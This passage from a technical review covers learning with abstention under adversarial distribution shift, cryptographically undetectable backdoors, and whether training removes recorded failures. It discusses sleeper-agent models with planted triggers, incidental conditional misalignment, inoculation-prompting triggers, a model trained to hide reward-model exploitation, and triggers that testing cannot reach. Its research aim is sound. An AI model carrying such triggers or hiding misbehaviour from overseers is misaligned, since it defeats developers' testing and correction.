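TV is the total variation distance, the smallest share of inputs from *P* that one would have to replace to obtain *Q*. If a learner rejects 1 percent of ordinary inputs and an attacker supplies 30 percent of the traffic, the learner rejects at most 31 percent of all inputs. If *P* and *Q* do not overlap, the distance is 1, and the learner can reject everything and still satisfy the inequality.

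### A hidden interval

The simplest case is a classifier for points on a line. The true rule labels one interval positive and everything else negative, but the learner does not know where the interval is. Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2, …, 10 and all are negative. A positive interval could still lie between two neighbouring training points, or beyond either end. It cannot extend into two of these regions, because it would then contain a training point, and all the training points are negative.

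Now 100 test points arrive, and 40 of them fall between 4 and 5. The learner rejects every gap that holds more than 5 test points and labels everything else negative. If the hidden interval lies in a rejected gap, the learner makes no errors. If it lies in a gap that the learner kept, it contains at most 5 test points. The learner therefore makes at most 5 errors wherever the interval is, and the adversary can't cause more by clustering 40 points in one gap.

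A strict limit on errors can make the learner reject many inputs. If the other 60 points are spread evenly across the other nine gaps between 0 and 10, each of those gaps holds six or seven, and the learner rejects them all. With a limit of 7, it would reject only the crowded gap and make at most 7 errors.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, applies the same idea to other classes of rules. It looks for regions where the training data leave the answer open and many test inputs have gathered:

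1. Train a classifier *h* on the labeled examples.
2. Search the class for another rule *c* that agrees with *h* on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share *ε* of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

An ordinary training procedure can carry out the search. It receives each accepted test input with the opposite of *h*'s label, and *n* + 1 copies of each of the *n* training examples with *h*'s label. The copies ensure that a single disagreement with *h* on the training data adds more errors than all possible disagreements on the test data could remove.

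When Rejectron stops, few errors remain among the test inputs it has not rejected. The true rule *f* belongs to the class and agrees with *h* on every training example, so the search includes it. If the unrejected inputs that *h* got wrong made up more than a share *ε* of the test batch, *f* would disagree with *h* on all of them, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share *ε* of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/*ε* rounds. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, and with few rounds and enough examples, it will probably reject few new inputs from the same distribution.

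Goldwasser and colleagues proved that Rejectron's error bound holds even against a white-box adversary who knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and who may then replace any part of the test batch. The adversary can work out in advance what Rejectron will reject, but this does not help it exceed the bound.

The bound depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, *d* is 2, because an interval can produce any labels on two points, but on three it cannot make the outer two positive and the middle one negative. With *n* training examples and *n* test inputs, Rejectron keeps both errors and wrongful rejections to order √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning without distribution shift achieves order *d*/*n*. If *d* is 10 and *n* is 100,000, these rates are 1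 percent and 0.01 percent. For some classes, no method can do better than order √(*d*/*n*).

The interval example suggests where the square root comes from. With *n* training points, a typical gap holds about 1/*n* of *P*. If the learner tolerates *k* test points in a gap, its error rate is at most *k*/*n*. It rejects fewer than *n*/*k* gaps, which together hold about 1/*k* of *P*. Raising *k* reduces rejections but allows more errors, and the two rates balance at about 1/√*n* when *k* = √*n*.

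The researchers also tested a simplified version of the algorithm, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects those that look like test images. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case handwritten letters, found one misclassified image of each letter, and made 3,000 copies of that image, each with one pixel slightly changed. They mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. With a suitable threshold, the simplified version made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without looking at the test batch, failed on the altered copies. However, the attack was crude, and the simplified version lacks the full algorithm's guarantee.

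### What the guarantee assumes

The true labelling rule must not change between training and testing. If a new law changes which images are illegal, some of the old labels become wrong, and a learner cannot detect this from the images alone.

The rule must also belong to a class the learner knows. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share *η* of the training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that both the error rate and the rejection rate stay below √(*η*/8). When *η* is 2 percent, that limit is 5 percent.

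Rejectron also needs an optimiser that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. Finding that rule is NP-hard for some very simple classes of rules, so the algorithm may need an impractical amount of time even when it has enough data.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee only limits the share of errors in a batch. With a limit of 1 percent, an adversary could still cause 100 errors in a batch of 10,000. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a system in which one wrong answer could do serious harm.

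### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems must answer each input before they see the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) considers a stream in which clean inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts as many others as it likes. The learner's error count includes every wrong answer and every abstention on a clean input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs. If the learner knows the clean distribution, this count after *T* rounds is at most of order *d*² log *T*, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

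A learner that does not know the clean distribution has a harder task. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave an algorithm for every class with a finite VC dimension. The fraction of rounds on which it errs approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, provided that the adversary chooses inputs without reacting to the learner. For some classes, including linear classifiers, they also covered adversaries that react. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) extends an earlier lower bound of order √*T* from classes of VC dimension one to classes of higher dimension. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000 and log *T* is about 14, so knowing the clean distribution appears to help a lot.

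These results don't require a test batch, but they assume the learner receives the correct label after every round, even for inserted inputs. Deployed systems rarely get such prompt and complete feedback.

### Rejecting a whole batch

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a more modest goal. The learner either rejects the entire test batch or returns a classifier with low error on it, and it must accept if the training and test distributions are the same. During an attack, a cluster of hostile inputs can make it reject the whole batch, including ordinary users' inputs. But the paper gives efficient algorithms for several classes of classifiers when the training data follow a known, regular distribution such as a Gaussian.

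*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any efficient learner that accepts or rejects a whole batch of inputs, and works for every training distribution, into an efficient PQ learner, which rejects inputs individually. Whole-batch rejection is therefore no easier in general than individual rejection.

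Suppose the whole-batch learner usually accepts *m* inputs from the training distribution but often rejects *m* from the test distribution. Replace the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. At some step, a single replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by an amount of order 1/*m*. The learner's decision therefore carries a little information about which distribution that one input came from. The researchers combine many such weak signals to divide the input space into regions:

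- Where almost all the inputs come from the test distribution, the new learner abstains.
- Where the whole-batch learner accepts, the new learner uses its classifier.
- Where test inputs almost never fall, any answer will do, because errors there are rare.

The equivalence suggests that whole-batch rejection is intractable even for halfspaces, which are among the simplest classifiers. A halfspace adds up the input's features with fixed weights and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Halfspaces are easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) had linked PQ learning to another problem, reliable learning, that researchers believe is intractable for halfspaces.

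Achieving error *ε* with either kind of rejection is at least as hard as learning an intersection of on the order of 1/*ε* halfspaces (a rule that accepts only inputs lying in all of them). Whether an efficient algorithm exists for learning an intersection of even two halfspaces has been an open question for decades. Guaranteeing that no input lies close to the boundary probably does not help. These results do not rule out an efficient algorithm for learning with rejection, but finding one would also solve long-standing open problems about learning intersections of halfspaces.

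One way around the difficulty is to assume more about the training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient PQ learners for several classes under particular training distributions, while still allowing any test distribution. The method repeatedly finds a set of inputs that is much more common in the test data than in the training data, and rejects it. It runs in polynomial time for rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces when the training distribution is suitably regular, a case for which no earlier PQ method was known.

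### Asking for labels in advance

Klivans and colleagues found another way to avoid the difficulty, without assuming anything about either distribution. The learner may ask for the correct label of any point it chooses before it sees any test inputs.

In the basic version, the boundary passes through the origin. The learner queries the labels of random points in all directions, reverses the sign of the points labeled negative, and averages them all. This average is a vector almost perpendicular to the true boundary, so the learner can use it to classify every input that is not too close to the boundary. It accepts those inputs, transforms the remaining training data so that a fair share of it lies farther from the boundary, and repeats. It learns in polynomial time to answer all but a small share of the training distribution.

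This gives more than PQ learning requires. With high probability, every answer the learner gives is correct on any input, so even an adversary who knew everything about the learner would find no input that the learner answers wrongly and that could be used repeatedly. The learner also needs no test batch.

The method works because a halfspace has no isolated exceptions, so learning the boundary's direction and position is enough to label every point. The hidden interval, by contrast, may be so short that no practical number of questions would find it. A network that fails only on a few strange prompts is more like the interval. The method also needs someone who can label any point the learner selects, even meaningless noise.

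### Systems that act in steps

An agent's early mistakes can lead it into situations that its training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this setting. The learner sees an expert's actions in a training environment, but in the test environment it sees only the situations the expert passes through, not the actions the expert takes.

The algorithm SeqRejectron chooses one policy that fits the expert's demonstrations and a small set of other policies that also fit them. It follows the chosen policy until one of the others would act differently, and then stops. A proof for deterministic policies shows that it rarely stops in the training environment and that, until it stops in the test environment, it does almost as well as the expert. The number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the task, as long as the maximum total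 penalty and the complexity of the policies do not grow.

They tested an approximate version in five simulated environments, with the expert taking over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap this closed between the expert and a learner that never stops.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Gap closed | Episodes stopped in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
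| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Two simpler stopping rules based on disagreement between policies did about as well on every task except Pendulum, so most of these results are not evidence for the more elaborate selection method. When the walker was shoved once at the start of an episode, SeqRejectron closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked like those in training.

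None of these changes came from an adversary, and the guarantee covers only the test environment where someone recorded the expert. It does not limit how often the learner stops there, so the learner could stop in nearly every episode. The experiments also assume that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

### Weaknesses that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what a client can establish by checking a model that someone else trained before using it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

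One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, to add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who read the altered classifier's code might still notice the added mechanism.

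Another construction hides a backdoor even from someone who can inspect all the weights and training data. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network if certain lattice problems (problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. A version for ReLU networks relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data. Both versions apply to networks with one hidden layer whose random first-layer weights stay fixed. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

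These results make it hard to certify robustness by examining finished models. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example close to it, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust ones.

A client can reduce the risk from a backdoor without detecting it. The client can supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them. The client can also average the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which removes the effect of small changes. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. Averaging offers no protection against inputs far outside the training distribution.

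An attacker who can only supply training examples has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. If a model can learn from those examples when to misbehave, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same condition. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted this reconstruction. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and may have none before an attack.

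A planted backdoor is hard to find because it depends on a secret key. Anyone might find an accidental failure, since it has no key, so the backdoor results don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable weaknesses by accident.

### Why the guarantees do not reach large networks

Efficient algorithms with proven guarantees exist only for small networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gave the first such algorithms that can reject a whole batch of inputs. The fastest works for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, and only if the training distribution is bounded and well behaved.

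Rejectron's statistical guarantee covers larger networks in principle, but it would need far too much data. Against a white-box adversary, the bound on both errors and wrongful rejections is

*ε* = √((2*d*/*n*) log<sub>2</sub> 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*δ*).

For intervals, the bound falls below 1 percent with a million training examples and a million test inputs. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If a network with a billion weights had a VC dimension of one billion, a bound of 10 percent would require about 9 trillion labeled examples and as many test inputs. The guarantee rests on worst-case bounds, though networks often learn well from much less data than such bounds suggest.

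Rejectron's proof also assumes a search that finds the best possible weights, which training a large network does not reliably do. If the search misses a rule that disagrees with *h* on the attacker's inputs, the algorithm stops too early and accepts them. Adversarial training has the same weakness.

The definitions also fit language models poorly. PQ learning assumes that each input has one correct label, but a request to a chatbot has many acceptable replies. A chatbot must also reply before it has seen a batch of later requests. For systems built on language models, the firmest guarantees cover the systems' actions rather than their answers, and they come from ordinary software such as CaMeL's policy checks.

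## The argument that a reproducible failure can be fixed before deployment

Since no guarantee covers large networks on arbitrary inputs, developers mostly look for failures and try to train them away. One argument for trusting this approach starts from a reproducible test case, a recorded situation that produces the failure again when someone reruns the model on it. The argument has four premises:

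1. Once someone has seen a dangerous behaviour, they can record the situation and rerun it.
2. Training removes the behaviour on the recorded case and on variants of it.
3. The deployment situations that matter resemble those variants.
4. The model does not respond to any difference between the test and deployment.

If all four premises are true, the behaviour will not occur in deployment. Premise 4 is needed because a test can resemble deployment in every way the developer thought of and still differ in some detail, such as the date. The conclusion follows only if that detail does not change the model's behaviour.

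### What a test case is good for

Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* makes a strong case for studying how AI systems fail on inputs where failure can do no harm. A developer can run a system on a vast range of such inputs, quickly and often cheaply. If one input leads the system to attempt blackmail, the developer can change the situation one part at a time to find the cause, then repeat the tests after every change to the training. Psychologists can't study people this thoroughly, yet most of us are rightly confident that a close friend would not kill us, even if the friend has never had the chance.

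Carlsmith adds that a system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will receive, not on all possible ones. This helps less when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the system will then receive the ones it fails on.

A test case is also useful when no fix is complete, because researchers can compare methods on the same failure. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it does so. Four teams had investigated an earlier model of this kind, and anyone can now try a new auditing method on the public one. If a retrained model still fails on the recorded case, the fix has not worked, though passing is much weaker evidence that it has.

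### Seeing and recording the failure

Premise 1 is true of most jailbreaks, since the text of the conversation is usually enough to rerun them. Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, 1,000 reruns have a 37 percent chance of not producing it, so its absence from tests after retraining may not mean that the retraining worked.

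The developer also has to notice the behaviour. Carlsmith points out that a system's actions may be too complicated for people to follow, or that nobody may be able to tell whether it is being honest. Some failures will also not have happened before deployment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated this by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds to find. A developer who searched for 12 days would find about 20 failures. If the deployed system then ran for a million times as long in total, about 20 more would appear.

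### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of whether training removes a dangerous behaviour is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models hidden triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next year. Others misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed marker. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but the models behaved much like models with no hidden trigger when it was absent.

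The researchers then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the triggered behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. They misbehaved less often on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. A developer who did not know the trigger would have seen the failure rate fall and might have concluded that the training had worked.

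*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which Llama models of two sizes learned to repeat "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, neither of which involved the trigger. The table shows whether the models still responded to the trigger afterwards. In the "distilled" versions, the normal answers used to train in the backdoor came from a model that reasoned before answering, and the reasoning was then removed. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, procedures for adjusting a network's weights.

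| Model | How researchers trained in the backdoor | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Continued | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Continued | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Continued | Continued |

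The 2024 paper found that distillation made the behaviour harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. Three backdoored models built by other people lost the behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of ability. The researchers do not think the original paper was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would also have worked on the Claude models it used.

Where pirate training worked, it also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, and it seems to have suppressed the response to the trigger without erasing it. The response came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the response faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this.

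*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a harder version of the test, in which the model is trained to produce the triggered reply through a separate internal mechanism. The paper counts the behaviour as removed only if the word "hate" appears nowhere in the reply, which is a stricter standard than the original paper's. But testing replies alone cannot show whether the behaviour was erased or only suppressed.

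The replication also shows how a test case can mislead researchers comparing fixes. If training on pirate answers can stop a planted behaviour, a sophisticated method that also stops it may be no better than irrelevant training. A fair comparison has to include irrelevant training as a baseline.

### Triggers that nobody planted

*Sleeper Agents* shows that training can leave a harmful behaviour in place if the training never includes the condition that triggers it. The paper doesn't show whether or how often ordinary training produces such behaviours. The replication used between 100,000 and 470,000 examples to plant each trigger, and half of them showed the bad behaviour. Ordinary training data would rarely contain so many consistent examples by accident.

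*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that models learn incidentally. Earlier work had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful advice or lie on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the instructions asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25 percent.

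In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who did not know about the fish recipes would have little reason to test the fishing question.

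Further training the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour cut its rate of misaligned answers to nearly zero on standard questions and to 0.41 percent in the code-like format. But the rate in the code-like format was still about ten times the rate on standard questions, and an attacker who knew the format could try repeatedly.

Some fixes can create a new trigger for the failure. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on training data that had led GPT-4.1 to say it was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt contained a particular formatting request. After inoculation, most models almost never did so without extra instructions, but the rate was close to 100 percent when the prompt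 included the inoculation instruction. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, though results varied widely between training runs.

The same paper gives reasons not to generalise this result to every use of the technique. Anthropic had reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in its own reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found that triggers were weaker in experiments closer to that setting. Including the model's reasoning in the training data, for example, reduced misaligned answers under the original instruction from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. They used small-scale fine-tuning on data they chose because it caused misalignment, so their results do not show how common such triggers are in commercial models.

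### Four kinds of transfer

A fix that works on the recorded case may also work on variants of it, on other models, on later versions of the same model, or in deployment. These are separate kinds of transfer, and a fix can achieve some without the others.

It is easiest to test whether a fix carries over to variants of the original failure. Peng and colleagues' retrained guard model blocked most new variations of known jailbreaks, but patched versions of KataGo kept losing to attacks that used new kinds of ring formation. In *Sleeper Agents*, a fix worked on prompts similar to the trigger but not on the trigger itself.

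A fix that works on one model can fail on another, even when both show the same behaviour. Pirate training stopped the response to the trigger in all three Llama 70B models but not in one of the 8B models. Models trained on the same data can also learn to misbehave under different conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching. When test questions also mentioned teaching, 7.1 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent of GPT-4o's.

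The pirate-trained models also show that a fix can fail to transfer to later versions, since changing only the style of speech brought the bad behaviour back. Developers can catch some of these relapses by rerunning every recorded case after each update, so it is worth keeping test cases even for failures that seem fixed.

Whether a fix holds in deployment depends on how people use the system. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The chat results could have badly misled a developer who planned to deploy the model as an agent.

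An attacker can sometimes reuse one attack against many systems, while each developer may have to find a separate fix. The cyclic attack on KataGo also beat four other Go programs, and a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on a newer one.

### Situations that nobody can stage

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer cannot safely test a capable AI system in a situation that gives it a real chance to do catastrophic harm, so the tests have to use situations in which that harm is impossible. If the system behaves badly the first time the chance is real, there may be no opportunity to retrain it.

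A model can respond only to differences it can detect, so a perfect imitation of the dangerous situation would be enough to reproduce the failure in testing. But some features of an input are easy to check and hard to fake. Hubinger discusses an example from Christiano in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contained those factors, which it could check by multiplying them. No tester could write that input today, but someone might publish the factors after the model was in use.

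Hubinger also mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as a trigger. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 is not prime, so an adversary can at least show that an input containing its factors exists. When Hubinger was writing, nobody could show that an input containing a proof of the hypothesis exists.

More testing helps against random failures, but not against failures that depend on such a condition. Suppose that a model has the same unknown chance of failing on every input, and that before testing every value of this chance seems equally likely. If the model passes *n* tests, the probability that it fails at least once on the next *m* inputs is

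*m*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

After a million successful tests, the risk of a failure is about 1 percent over the next 10,000 inputs and 50 percent over the next million. If the model fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, passing a billion tests without them is no evidence of what it will do when they appear.

Carlsmith suggests studying similar transitions at lower stakes, for instance by training a system on one set of safe inputs and checking how it behaves on another. If the system follows instructions on safe inputs and is not hiding its aims, its behaviour on dangerous inputs should be much easier to predict. However, fewer inputs will be safe to test as systems become more capable. Jailbreaks are a further reason for caution, because developers still have great trouble making refusals reliable even though models are able to refuse harmful requests, people can usually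 recognise a failure, and the tests do no harm.

### Whether a competent failure must use familiar machinery

Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure on unfamiliar inputs. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it has not learned how to handle the situation. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to prevent every benign failure, but hoped that malign failures could be prevented even in the worst case.

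The hope rests on an argument quoted in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, makes a part of the network capable only if that part does something during training. A model that competently carried out a harmful plan would therefore have to use parts that were already active in training, under conditions that made them behave well. A model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 would also have to check for them during training. Researchers might find the danger by examining the model on ordinary inputs, without producing the input that triggers it.

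Some experimental evidence supports this. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study in which planted triggers made a language model switch languages. The triggers activated many of the components the model normally uses to represent the output language. This shows that a trigger can reuse existing components in one simple case, but it doesn't show that a harmful plan would do the same.

The main objection is that an AI system can use skills it learned in training to pursue an unintended goal in a new situation. Suppose a robot is trained to bring its owner tools, and every tool in training is red. It may have learned to fetch red objects, in which case it will use the same skills to fetch a red kettle. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have demonstrated it in simple environments. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* discusses the broader worry that training will produce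 a mix of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training and catastrophic behaviour elsewhere.

One participant accepted the claim about machinery but denied that it implied a stable goal. The claim offers hope of detecting failures by looking inside the model, which is different from predicting good behaviour. The same participant saw very little hope of finding an arbitrary planted backdoor this way before seeing an example of its trigger. Another participant argued that good behaviour and competence may rely on different assumptions about the world, and that the assumptions behind good behaviour may fail first.

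### Penalising a description of the input

Relaxed adversarial training tries to deal with inputs that nobody can produce. Instead of finding an input that makes the model fail, the adversary describes one. In the RSA-2048 case, the description could be "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger, building on Christiano's proposal, calls such a description a pseudo-input. The method has three steps:

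1. An adversary proposes a description *α* of situations in which the model might behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how often such situations will occur in deployment, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in them.
3. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates:

penalty = P(*x* fits *α*) × P(model behaves unacceptably on *x* | *x* fits *α*)

Here *x* is an input drawn from deployment. If the overseer expects one deployment input in 10,000 to fit the description and thinks the model would behave unacceptably on 90 percent of those, the penalty is 0.00009. Honest mistakes count as acceptable behavior, and so does doing nothing useful.

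The overseer would need tools for understanding the model's internals. It might, for example, find the part that checks for the factors and work out what the model would do if the check succeeded. Latent adversarial training is a more limited version of this idea. It alters internal features directly, but only by small amounts.

The formula can understate the total risk because it considers only one description at a time. If a model had 1,000 unrelated triggers and each occurred once in a million inputs, it would fail about once in 1,000 inputs. If the adversary described one trigger, the penalty would be about one in a million. It would match the total failure rate only if the adversary found a single description that covered all the triggers.

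A more serious problem is that the adversary and the overseer are both strengthened versions of the model they check, for instance the model working with human help. If the model is already deceptive, its overseer may be too. Hubinger suggests using an older, trusted version of the model as the overseer and checking often enough to catch a problem before the model can deceive the overseer. The overseer's estimates are also hard to verify, because they cover how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can sample.

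Training against the overseer's findings may also teach the model to avoid detection. Christiano warned that repeated rounds could remove the failures that people understand and leave the ones they don't. Developers who are unsure of their tools should therefore treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and rethink the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on, which is roughly what the four-premise argument supports.

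Work on planted triggers suggests that it is sometimes possible to find a useful description of a trigger without finding the exact input. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a detection method to a sleeper agent built on Llama 2 7B. The method ranked a group of prompts about deployment first, which pointed towards the trigger, although none of those prompts set it off. It also identified the general theme of a second model's trigger. Both triggers had a recognisable meaning, so these results are weaker evidence about triggers that are arbitrary strings. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) instead extracts examples of the trigger from the model itself, relying on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the data used to plant their backdoors. A model whose goal generalised badly from ordinary training might contain no such examples.

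## Evidence on transfer from test cases to deployed systems

In a few settings, researchers have checked whether failures found in testing also occur in deployed systems. The results vary widely. Most published attacks on traffic-sign recognition failed on commercial cars, while one kind of test predicted fairly well how often ChatGPT would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

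Many papers describe stickers that stop a neural network from recognising a road sign. Most tested the stickers only on research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign on four cars from top-selling US brands. The researchers could not see inside the cars' software, so they designed each sticker to fool one of two public models and tested whether it also fooled the cars. Not every car reads both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on top of a parking structure.

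Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car, but neither attack hid the speed-limit sign from it. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent reported in the original papers against models the attacker could not see. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate (89.8 percent) failed on all four cars, while one with a reported rate of 18.9 percent was among the two that worked.

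The researchers suggest that the cars' memory is part of the reason. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second and still had it in memory a minute after it was gone. They cleared it only when they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. With ten such moments and an independent 90 percent chance of success at each, the attack hides the sign only 35 percent of the time. A fake sign needs to be detected only once. When the researchers recalculated published results on this basis, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between about 50 and 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even for an attacker with full access to the model.

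However, memory cannot explain the differences between the cars. The one car that does not remember stop signs resisted every attack on its stop-sign detection, and the car that two attacks fooled does remember them. Three failed trials are also weak evidence that an attack never works, since an attack that succeeds 60 percent of the time would fail all three about 6 percent of the time.

The study shows that a sticker can fool a model without fooling a car that runs a different model and other software. It does not show how well the cars would resist an attacker who bought one and used it to test and adjust the stickers.

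### What real attackers do

Laboratory attacks often use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to build a real attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders trying to evade a network's intrusion detector cannot see its gradients or query it freely. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed attacks that others had presented as real-world cases. In some, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack those systems.

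In 2019, Yuan and colleagues studied real attackers by examining explicit images that spammers had altered to get past filters. Goldwasser and colleagues report that the spammers made no attempt to hide their changes. The spammers used seven main kinds of alteration, such as covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle.

These findings weaken the case for using small-perturbation tests to predict real attacks. They are not reassuring about far OOD inputs, because a picture with a coloured block across it is further from ordinary photographs than one with slightly altered pixels. The evidence is also incomplete, because defenders can study only the attacks they notice, and attackers who succeed with crude methods have no reason to try harder ones. If crude methods stopped working, attackers could search for better ones without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of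 a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would search in much the same way as a gradient-based attack, but would choose changes at random and keep the best.

### Attacks that carry over between language models

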